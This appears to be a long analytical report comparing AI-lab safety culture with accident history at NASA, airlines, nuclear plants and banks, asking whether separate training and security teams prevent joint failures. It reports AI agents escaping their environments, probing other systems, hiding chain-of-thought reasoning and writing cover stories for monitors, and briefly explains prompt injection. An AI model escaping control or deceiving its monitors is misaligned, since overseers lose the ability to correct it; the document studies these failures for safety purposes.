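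Accidents may also affect the survey. Someone who has just seen a colleague hurt is likely to score managers lower, even if the managers behave as they always did. To examine this problem, Beus, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) in *Safety Climate and Injuries* separated studies that measured injuries before the survey from those that measured them afterward. Past injuries predicted an organization's later safety climate somewhat better than its climate predicted later injuries. Both correlations were modest, between about −0.2 and −0.3. Of the topics the surveys covered, managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

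So measured culture probably helps predict future safety, but not very well for any one organization. The meta-analyses also mostly cover injuries such as falls and cuts, which are frequent enough to study. A joint failure at an AI developer is more like the loss of a shuttle, and a workplace with few minor injuries can still have a catastrophe. Published studies comparing safety culture scores with incidents across AI developers are hard to find. A survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026 would have reflected the attack on Hugging Face as well as the habits that preceded it.

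### Is culture only a label for past accidents?

Critics of the concept object that, after any disaster, investigators treat the disaster as proof of a bad culture and then use that culture to explain the disaster.

The Challenger commission mistook some of NASA's routine terms for warnings. Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, where they appeared because NASA required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. "Catastrophe" was also an official category, which NASA had assigned to more than 700 parts, but the commission treated an engineer's use of the word as a desperate warning.

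In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, Antonsen (2009) found a similar mismatch between a staff survey on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, and the investigation that followed a gas blowout there in 2004. The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform's culture, and the investigators gave a much darker one. Perhaps the survey missed serious problems, or perhaps the investigators overstated the problems because they knew about the blowout. Either possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to measure culture before an accident.

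The best reply to the objection about hindsight is that some people identify the problem in advance. In March 2000, almost three years before the loss of Columbia, an independent team warned NASA against the tendency to "accept risk solely because of prior success". But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle, and with that many, one or two were likely to contain a warning that matched whatever went wrong next.

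Normalization of deviance is easier to defend as an explanation than culture in general, because documents written before an accident can establish most of it. For example, the booster manager's waivers were issued before the Challenger accident, so they can be identified without knowing how the flight ended.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had also applied the idea to AI before the 2026 incidents, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer, summarizes Rehberger's argument that organizations that relax their safety practices without bad consequences will build the relaxed practices into their culture. Willison connects this to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page. He worries that nobody will take the attack seriously until it causes a spectacular loss.

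People can become complacent when they see no harm, as Rehberger and Willison argued, but that doesn't confirm their account of what happened at OpenAI. Prompt injection is an attack by outsiders, whereas OpenAI's agents got out on their own. AI developers also have few agreed standards for how far to trust an agent, so their practices can become lax without anyone approving an exception.

OpenAI's plan to set severity thresholds for responding to misconduct during training could supply such a standard. The thresholds could drift as NASA's did if staff adjust them to permit whatever misconduct they tolerated in the last model. But if OpenAI keeps a dated copy of each version and records the reasons for every change, an investigator could check for that drift before an accident.

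## How do deadlines, pay and competition weaken both safeguards at once?

People who take safety seriously may still neglect it if their employer rewards other work or gives them too little time. An AI developer's training and security teams both do careful work that seldom produces anything a manager can count, and both have to finish it before the same launch.

### Pay for work that managers can measure

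*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. In a simple version with two tasks, the employee is content to work a certain number of hours a week and does not mind how he divides them, so on a fixed wage he divides them as his employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus of $10 for each hour's worth of output on the task it can measure, every hour on the other task costs him $10, and he gives that task up. An employer that needs both tasks does better to pay no bonus. The model can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond to a bonus.

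Real employees rarely go that far. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) describes workers who try harder at well-rewarded tasks and underperform at poorly rewarded ones. In the paper's model, firms respond by giving each worker a narrower job, but they have less reason to do so when workers are motivated by their own moral standards. Many people at AI developers seem to care about safety for its own sake. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, write that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition about pacing AI development.

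It is hard to measure how well people check a model's trained values or maintain its access controls. A reviewer who reads a hundred training tasks closely and finds nothing wrong hands in the same report as one who skims them. A security engineer who deletes an old password may prevent a break-in without anyone knowing. Paying for results doesn't easily solve this, because a bonus for each flaw found would reward people for finding trivial ones.

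Anthropic's training backlog in spring 2026 fits this pattern. New training environments are easy to count, but checking whether one teaches a model to cheat takes careful work. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized what a model wrote in its chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Code would get this messy if nobody were rewarded for maintaining it, but it would also get messy at a fast-growing company that paid everyone a fixed wage. Anthropic does not say whether bonuses or promotions played any part.

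AI developers also commonly pay their staff partly in shares, which gives both teams a stake in the company's growth. This probably has little effect on an engineer's daily decisions, since skipping one review hardly changes the share price. Executives own more shares and have more influence over their value. Pay is therefore more likely to weaken both safeguards by influencing the launch dates executives set than by influencing individual decisions on either team.

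### One deadline and two shorter checks

Suppose that a new model has a defect in its refusals and that there is also a hole in the access controls around it. Before the launch, the training team looks for the defect and the security team looks for the hole. In this invented example, each team misses its problem after t days of checking with probability

P(miss) = e^(−t/4).

Each day of checking therefore has about a 22% chance of finding a problem that the earlier days missed. The company plans ten days for each check, then moves the launch to an earlier date and leaves five.

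| Days for training check | Days for security check | Training team misses | Security team misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 8% | 29% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 29% | 29% | 8% |
| 15 | 15 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.06% |

The earlier launch makes each team about three and a half times as likely to miss its problem, and makes it twelve times as likely that both teams miss theirs. The chance that both miss is then 8%, the same as if the company had run one full ten-day check and no second check.

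A manager who looks at one team at a time may not notice the damage. The tenth day of a check lowers that team's miss rate only from 10.5% to 8.2%, so cutting it seems to do little harm. If the managers of both teams make the same cut, the joint miss rate rises by about 65%.

The formula wrongly treats all days as equal. Extra staff can make up for lost time on work that is easy to divide, such as reading transcripts. But a test that takes a week to run can't finish on a five-day schedule, so the team will have to drop it.

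### What OpenAI's staff say about release pressure

Complaints that OpenAI put products ahead of both safeguards go back at least to 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of its research on controlling future AI systems. In a statement excerpted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, he said the company should devote much more attention to security, monitoring, preparedness and safety. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, recalls his complaint that the company prioritized "shiny products".

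OpenAI also reportedly squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into one week that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggests that either OpenAI accepted risks to society for commercial success or its managers thought people were exaggerating the dangers of current AI. If the managers thought the model was harmless, the cause was a shared assumption, and moving the launch date would not have changed their minds.

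The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from The New York Times. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

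OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some AI development. It also said it acted immediately on flaws that independent security researchers had reported, but the researchers say the company initially disregarded their reports.

The emails link a release date to weak monitoring, which is part of access controls. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym without its chain-of-thought monitors, but the published account doesn't show whether the two employees were thinking of that kind of test. There is less evidence that deadlines also damaged training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told The New York Times that OpenAI had both very bad security and sloppy training practices, and that other AI companies were not much better. This is an outsider's opinion, and he did not say that launch dates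 were the reason. Most of the attack also came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch date could have rushed its training.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought it nearly impossible to change the company's approach from inside because everything moved so fast. If he is right that OpenAI mostly repairs problems after they appear, each new model could expose unrepaired faults in both its trained values and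 its access controls.

Similar worries exist at Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. These are fears about future decisions, and people who speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues.

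### Competition over models that people can monitor

Competition can weaken both safeguards at once if it leads a company to choose a design that makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read. The team that trains the model's values and the team that controls its access would both lose some of the information they get from its chain of thought. OpenAI used its research model's chain of thought to find out how often the model had probed other systems during training, and OpenAI's monitors use chains of thought to alert the security team when an agent tries to escape.

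The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions opaque recurrence, a feature of OpenAI's Astra model that could make it harder to monitor how the model handles requests. Korbak and colleagues say the most advanced models are already becoming harder to monitor. The design may not be the only reason, since Mills's sources say some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

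A developer that gives up a powerful but unreadable design risks falling behind a rival that uses it. OpenAI and the three former employees agree that keeping models readable requires a commitment from the whole industry. Anthropic similarly says that a company's leaders can decide to slow down their own company, but that preventing a race to the bottom between companies takes coordination with government and a way to verify that everyone complies. Separating the training team from the security team would do little to relieve this pressure, because it comes from outside the company and affects the model both teams have to work with.

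### The October 2026 dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed the three employees who wrote the letter: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of its information-handling rules, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

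In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said they encouraged critical debate and forgave good-faith mistakes.

The three give different accounts of what the company told them. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on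 commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking secret details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. All three deny being the source of a press leak about the designs and say nobody explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

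Outsiders cannot settle the dispute while OpenAI keeps its evidence private, and the three have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Both sides could be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, so someone could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do the job.

The dismissals could make other employees less willing to report problems. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi expects less trust and open speech even if the company was justified. In an X post quoted by The Hans India, Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening.

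Suppose three people on the training team each notice a sign that a model is cheating, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 12.5%. If fear lowers each person's chance of reporting it to 20%, the chance that nobody does rises to 51%. If the same odds apply to three people on the security team who notice an open connection, fear raises the chance that neither problem is reported from 1.6% to 26%, without any change in the checks themselves.

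A company that never enforced its confidentiality rules could lose details of its models' designs, which can be worth a great deal to a competitor. Access controls protect these secrets as well as systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic recently agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but excluded model designs because it considers them especially likely to leak. OpenAI's wish to protect its designs is therefore not by itself a sign that it wants to silence its safety staff.

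How far fear spreads probably depends on whether the remaining staff understand what the three did wrong. If they know which rule somebody broke, they can follow it and keep reporting problems, but otherwise they may avoid every conversation that could get them into trouble, including those with METR. OpenAI has ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could publish clear rules on how its staff may work with outside safety groups, as the three ask in their letter.

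There is little evidence yet on whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. People were still talking to Mills in November, but an anonymous conversation with a reporter doesn't immediately stop a dangerous test. OpenAI has also continued to work with outsiders. In a pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

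### Anthropic's written commitments

Commercial pressure could also lead a company to relax its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and the company has twice eased the policy in ways relevant here.

In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard to cover fewer insider threats. The change directly relaxed requirements only for access controls. But an insider who copied the model's weights could also train away its refusals, so the change could indirectly weaken trained values too.

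In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A commitment like this gives a company a reason to maintain both its model's trained values and its access controls, because a serious weakness in either would oblige it to stop. Dropping the commitment weakened that reason for both.

Neither change shows that competition was the motive. A company might narrow a standard to avoid making a promise it cannot keep. Anthropic also still paused some work after the commitment ended, freezing changes to its training environments two months later. But leaders who can rewrite a rule when it becomes a burden can relax both safeguards in one document, and they are most likely to want to when competition is most intense.

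### When the same leaders strengthen both safeguards

Several decisions in 2026 went against the companies' commercial interests. During Anthropic's security effort that spring, its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams that had switched to security work had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old projects. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some out of use until people could review them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more time for security.

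OpenAI made similar sacrifices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August the company was still pausing some work on its models and delaying the release of Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices. A spokesperson told Mills that by November OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow future releases.

Anthropic's exit criteria partly address the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. An engineer who cannot return to her own project until she has removed a list of old permissions has a clear reason to remove them. But the criteria give her no such reason to do work that nobody thought to list, and Anthropic's spring effort missed the tests run by outside partners.

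The timing of these decisions affects how much we can infer from them about incentives. OpenAI introduced its measures after a public attack had made neglect embarrassing and expensive, so an executive who cared only about the company's reputation might have ordered them too. Anthropic began its security effort months before its incidents became known, but it still had a commercial reason to act. Its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and a theft of the weights would have hurt the business.

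If leaders' concern for the two safeguards rises and falls together, both safeguards can therefore become stronger or weaker together. In the deadline example, suppose the company gives each check five days before one launch and, after a scare, fifteen days before the next. Each team still gets ten days on average, as originally planned. But the joint miss rate averages 4.1%, six times the 0.7% that a steady ten days would give, because almost all the joint misses happen at the hurried launch. If the security team instead had fifteen days whenever the training team had five, and five whenever the training team had fifteen, the joint miss rate would be 0.7% at every launch.

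## Which team separations have reduced joint failures in other industries?

Airlines, nuclear plants, NASA and banks have long split work across different people, days, budgets and departments to try to keep one mistake from defeating all their safeguards. Many of these separations followed an accident, and people have rarely measured whether they helped.

### One missing part in three engines

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau on May 5, 1983, with 172 people on board. The plane had three engines and could fly safely on two. When oil pressure fell in one engine, the captain shut it down and turned back. The other two engines then stopped, and the plane glided without power for about five minutes before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. The plane landed in Miami, and no one was injured.

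The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, traced the loss of oil in all three engines to missing rubber O-rings (*Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report*, 1984). Mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in each engine during the night. The plug collects metal particles from the oil, which are an early sign that an engine is failing. Each plug should have had two O-rings to seal it, but none of the three had any.

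The crew at first blamed the gauges, because the captain put the chance of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions". If the engine failures had been independent, the chance would have been far smaller. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 of these plugs since October 1981, and O-rings had been missing in four earlier incidents. If mechanics leave out the O-rings once in 25,000 changes, three independent changes would all go wrong about once in 16 trillion.

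Two mechanics left out the O-rings. One serviced two of the engines and the other serviced the third. They normally took plugs with O-rings already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stockroom. Each came in a sealed package with a "serviceable" tag, and both men assumed it was ready to install. Their instructions required them to fit new O-rings every time, but they were used to signing for a step that someone else had done.

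They also shared an inadequate test. One of them turned each engine over with its starter for about ten seconds and they saw no leaks, but Eastern later found that a leak would take about 20 seconds to show. Dividing the engines between two people therefore did not prevent a joint failure, because both relied on the same stockroom, assumption and test.

More frequent checks, meant to improve safety, had made the mistake more likely. Eastern used to check the plugs about every 90 flight hours, but after several engine failures the manufacturer recommended checking them every 25. From September 1981, Eastern's mechanics opened the oil systems about four times as often, and they usually checked all of a plane's engines on one visit.

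### Why the outside checks missed it

Eastern had 12 incidents involving the plugs or their seals in the 20 months before the accident. Each time, its managers concluded that a mechanic had made a mistake and that the procedure was sound.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, missed the pattern even though it was a separate organization with no stake in Eastern's schedule and made about 500 inspections of the airline between October 1982 and May 1983. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), the FAA's chief maintenance inspector for Eastern knew about all 12 incidents but treated each as an isolated case. He reviewed the airline's own reports and accepted its explanation, agreeing that retraining or disciplining the mechanic was enough.

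Eastern's flight safety department might have noticed too, since it could compare data from different parts of the airline. But it had only two people after losing its analyst that year, and it did not receive all the maintenance reports.

After the accident, Eastern began to supply the O-rings in a separate packet attached to the plug, so that mechanics had to fit them themselves. It also required mechanics to run each engine on its starter for at least 30 seconds. In the 16 months ending with Flight 855, problems with the plugs had shut down engines on five occasions. The NTSB knew of none in the next ten months. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of ten months without such a shutdown would have been only about 4%.

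This before-and-after result is rare but small, and the mechanics may have been more careful simply because of the accident. Eastern's two changes to the job made the omission easier to notice and gave the final test enough time to work, but neither change separated the people involved.

### The rule against servicing both engines together

US rules for extended operations (ETOPS) address this kind of mistake. For twin-engine airliners, these operations are flights more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. The rules bar an airline from doing "dual maintenance", which is work on the same or a similar critical system on both engines during one visit, if a mistake could make the system fail. The Federal Register (2007) explains the FAA's reasoning and gives the example of a mechanic who leaves O-rings out of several engines.

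If dual maintenance is unavoidable, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who works on both. In either case, a qualified person must then test the work on the ground, and in flight if the airline's maintenance programme requires it.

The main rule requires the engines to be serviced at different times. If a mechanic services only the left engine tonight, a mistake will probably stop only that engine tomorrow, and the plane can fly home on the right one. The exception assigns the engines to different people, which is weaker protection, as the two mechanics in Miami showed. The compulsory test partly makes up for this, provided that it lasts long enough to reveal a leak.

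The first published version of the rule was so broad that airlines could not have worked on more than one critical system of any kind during a visit and would have had to bring the plane in separately for each. The FAA narrowed the wording in February 2007. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, still listed the limits on dual maintenance in February 2026.

Engine shutdowns became less frequent under ETOPS, but the FAA (2007) gives no separate figure for the effect of limits on dual maintenance, which were already part of its guidance before 2007. Before ETOPS began in 1985, the FAA thought the best rate the industry could achieve was 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. The rate later fell to 0.01 or lower, even as ETOPS flights by twin-engine planes grew from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. The FAA credits this improvement to better designs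 and aggressive maintenance programmes.

The shutdown rate is also the wrong measure here because it counts single engines, whereas the limits on dual maintenance are meant to stop both engines from failing on the same flight. Suppose one engine has stopped three hours from an airport. At a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an independent second engine would fail during those three hours about once in 33,000 times. If just 1% of shutdowns came from a maintenance mistake that was sure to stop the other engine too, the chance of the second engine failing would be at least 1%, or more than 300 times as high. The single-engine rate could be very low in both cases.

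Maintaining each engine separately does not prevent failures from other shared causes. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that landed without power, one in 1983 because it had taken on too little fuel and one in 2001 because its crew did not know about a leak. Both engines on each plane depended on the same fuel, so the FAA turned instead to a warning that sounds while there is still enough fuel to divert.

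The ETOPS maintenance rules would not have covered Flight 855, which had more than two engines. The FAA excluded such planes because it thought modern engines were reliable enough and the extra engines gave sufficient protection.

### Different crews and different days at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has duplicate pumps, valves and generators that sit idle until an emergency, so a maintenance mistake can stay hidden for weeks. When the accident at Three Mile Island began in 1979, closed valves blocked both lines of the backup system that should have supplied water to the steam generators. Staff had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier. The second line therefore gave no protection until operators discovered the problem eight minutes later, though investigators concluded that the delay had little effect on the outcome.

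Plants can reduce this risk by testing duplicate equipment on different days. Suppose a plant tests each of two generators every 60 days, and a common cause could disable both at any time. If staff test both on the same day, the fault will last 30 days on average before they find it. If they test the generators 30 days apart, they will run a test every 30 days and the fault will last 15 days on average. This works only if staff who find a fault in one generator immediately check the other.

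Staggering the work also gives a crew a chance to discover that it has set one generator wrongly before it touches the second. Using a different crew for the second generator prevents one person's habits from causing the same mistake on both. It does not help if the written procedure is wrong, since both crews will follow it.

The best records of such failures come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, which collects cases from several countries of a shared cause impairing two or more components. The agency says no other international project gathers and analyses as much data on common causes. Members' access to the database is limited by how much they contribute to it, so outsiders depend on published analyses.

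The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025) examines mistakes that people make before an emergency starts, usually during testing or maintenance. According to a summary by OurEnergyPolicy, an online library of energy research, the report covers 51 "complete" events, the most serious kind, in which every component in the group fails. For each event, analysts recorded the cause and the coupling factor, which is what linked the failures, such as a shared crew or procedure. Analysts who estimate human error at nuclear plants typically leave many of these links out of their models, according to the same summary. Official estimates may therefore make duplicate systems look more independent than they are.

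The 51 events show that human mistakes can disable every copy of a system, but we can't use them to estimate the share of common-cause failures that comes from maintenance, because the analysts chose them for involving human failure. Wider analyses of the database have found that human actions during design or operation cause most complete failures, and that manufacturing faults are less important. That category is too broad to show maintenance's share, since it includes design mistakes, which splitting maintenance between two crews would not prevent.

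Even with an exact share, we could not tell whether separate crews help without knowing how often plants use them. Suppose a database lists 100 joint failures caused by maintenance, 80 where one crew had worked on both systems and 20 where two crews had. If plants gave both systems to one crew 90% of the time, separate crews would have more than twice the failure rate of single crews, because they caused 20 failures in 10% of the work while single crews caused 80 in the other 90%. A published comparison that accounts for how often plants use each arrangement is hard to find.

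### Points for separation in IEC 61508

Engineers who cannot wait for such data can use a checklist in an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It helps them estimate the beta factor, or share of failures with a common cause. They earn points for precautions such as physical separation, diversity, procedures, training and control of the environment.

Some of the questions concern people. The checklist asks whether designers of duplicate channels worked without communicating, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and whether maintenance staff have learned about the causes of common-cause failures. The total then determines the beta factor for a simple pair of channels:

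| Total score | Beta factor for control logic | Beta factor for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

Each precaution has up to two values, X and Y. X is the part of its benefit that automatic self-tests can increase, and Y is the part that they can't. For failures that the self-tests miss, the score is X + Y. For failures that they detect, it is

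X(Z + 1) + Y,

where Z is larger when the self-tests are more thorough and more frequent. A pair of control channels with X = 40 and Y = 35 scores 75, so its beta factor is 1%. If Z is 1.5, its score for detected failures rises to 135 and the beta factor falls to 0.5%. The reason for this bonus is that a common cause often disables two channels some time apart, and a quick test can raise the alarm after the first.

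Because the points are added together, a company with one maintenance crew can get the same beta factor as a company with two by doing more training. The beta factor also changes only when the score moves into a different row of the table. Using separate crews might raise a system's score from 68 to 71 and halve its estimated beta factor, but the same three points would change nothing for a system that starts at 80. No score brings the beta factor to zero, which is sensible because separation never makes two channels fully independent.

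The standard states that the scores it gives precautions are based on engineering judgement. The checklist therefore records how much experts think separate maintenance helps compared with other precautions, and a company's high score is not evidence that the experts are right. Hauge and colleagues derived their beta factors for petroleum equipment from operating records, but a single figure for a type of valve does not show how much each precaution contributed. The annex is also meant for hardware failures, so applying its percentages to a model's trained values would be hard to justify.

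### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA's response to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 went beyond separating maintenance crews. Before the accident, the shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its budget and schedule and could also waive its technical requirements. Pressure to meet a launch date could therefore weaken both the engineering work and the decision about whether it was good enough.

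The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

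NASA set up the authority in early 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior engineers in each technical field. When the shuttle returned to flight that July, its fuel tank again shed a large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. Engineers had looked at that part of the tank beforehand and judged it safe to fly, an ordinary mistake that their separate budget did not prevent.

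The next launch was a better test of the authority's independence. At a review in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed launching because of the risk from foam on another part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

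The review suggests that independence had made it easier to object, since the Columbia board had found NASA's safety staff silent. But Griffin was responsible for both the shuttle's schedule and its safety, so one person still oversaw both of the lines that NASA had separated. The shuttle's safe return does not show that he was right about the foam, for the reason Vaughan gave about the O-rings on Challenger.

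In *Risk Analysis of the NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson, who had co-authored the experiment with 27 programs, and Nicolas Dulac simulated how the new authority's influence might change over the years. In some runs it remained effective and kept risk down, but in others it gradually lost support and risk climbed again. The results depend on assumptions Leveson and Dulac chose, but they show how people can stop listening to an authority that is still independent, a weakness that wouldn't appear on a chart of reporting lines.

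NASA soon reorganized the authority. It now has separate branches for engineering, safety and health, and NASA's rules still require their funding to come from outside the projects they oversee. Because the arrangement changed, a simple before-and-after comparison is harder.

The shuttle's later record cannot settle the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, which ended with the loss of Columbia, and none in the 22 after that. If the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun to inspect each shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so even a statistically convincing improvement would have had several possible causes.

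### Three lines of control at JPMorgan

Banks commonly use the three lines model. The first line is the business units, which take risks and are expected to manage them. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and check that the business units stay within them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board, so executives cannot easily suppress its findings. The model is meant to stop a trader's desire for profit from influencing everyone who reviews the trades.

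JPMorgan had all three lines in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay. In the first line, traders built enormous positions and valued them too favorably.

The second line relied on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012, the office adopted a new model that cut its estimate by about half. A specialist in the same office had developed the model, and one of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. A separate group at the bank reviewed and approved the model. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was under pressure to get below its risk limit.

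Internal auditors, the third line, criticized the office's controls at the end of March, after the positions had grown too large to sell easily. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, later concluded that internal audit of this trading had been ineffective.

The bank had ample warning, as a US Senate investigation counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and alerts in the first four months of the year. But the new model made the most prominent measure look better while the danger was growing. The pressure that led the office to want the model also seems to have weakened the review of it. Although the three lines had different managers, the second accepted a number from the first, much as Eastern's mechanics accepted a tag from the stockroom.

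One failure does not prove that the three lines are useless. A risk manager who talks a trader out of a bad position leaves no loss to investigate, so the public record contains mostly failures. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), Arndorfer and Minto say the model often disappoints because business units profit from taking risks and second lines lack independence or the skill to challenge traders. They propose treating regulators and outside auditors as a fourth line. This would help only if the fourth line did its own analysis, which the FAA's inspectors at Eastern did not do.

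Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed adapting the model to AI developers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, he argues that it could expose risks that nobody is responsible for and help a board oversee its executives. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, he argues for the third line, a team that reports directly to the board and could also receive complaints from whistleblowers, but he concedes that little empirical evidence supports the benefits. The model also separates the people who do the work from the people who check it, while this problem requires separating the training team from the security team, which the model does not do by itself.

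### Measured effects and rules adopted after accidents

| What was kept separate | Common cause it addresses | Evidence of an effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance of two aircraft engines, by visit or technician | One mistake repeated on both engines | Fewer single-engine shutdowns, but from a whole package of measures | Shared fuel, parts and procedures |
| Testing of duplicate nuclear equipment, by day or crew | Hidden faults and repeated mistakes | Arithmetic and case records, without a comparison of crews | Errors in design or written procedures |
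| Duplicate electronic channels and the people who maintain them | Several, including shared staff | Expert judgement | Whatever the checklist omits |
| NASA's technical authority, by budget and reporting line | Pressure from cost and schedule | One open dissent and 22 safe flights | The administrator's final decision |
| Banks' three lines, by department | Traders' incentives | Mostly published failures | Shared models and data |

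Only the first row shows a measured improvement that involves a separation, and we cannot tell how much of it the separation caused. The ten clear months at Eastern have a more specific explanation, but they followed a better test and a more noticeable part rather than a separation. NASA's authority is the clearest case of a structure adopted in response to an accident. Such a structure may still be wise, since investigators often understand an accident in great detail, but they design the remedy for an accident that has already happened.

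Joint failures are usually too rare for a before-and-after comparison. The shuttle programme, for example, had two losses in 30 years. If a separation halved the rate of joint failures, an industry would need to see roughly 24 before the change and 12 in an equal period afterwards to show the reduction at the usual 5% level of significance.

Lesser faults are more common, so an airline could record how often inspectors find the same maintenance mistake on two engines of one plane, including mistakes caught before take-off. It could then compare planes whose engines were serviced in the same visit with planes whose engines were serviced in separate visits. Eastern's reporting system had recorded 12 smaller incidents that the airline could have learned from before Flight 855.

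## When does separating the teams make both safeguards weaker?

Separate teams can each have only half the evidence of a fault. If a model starts to get around its limits, the training team may notice strange reasoning while the security team notices strange network traffic. If neither knows enough to stop the run, the fault stays in both the model and the network.

### Warnings that don't reach the right people

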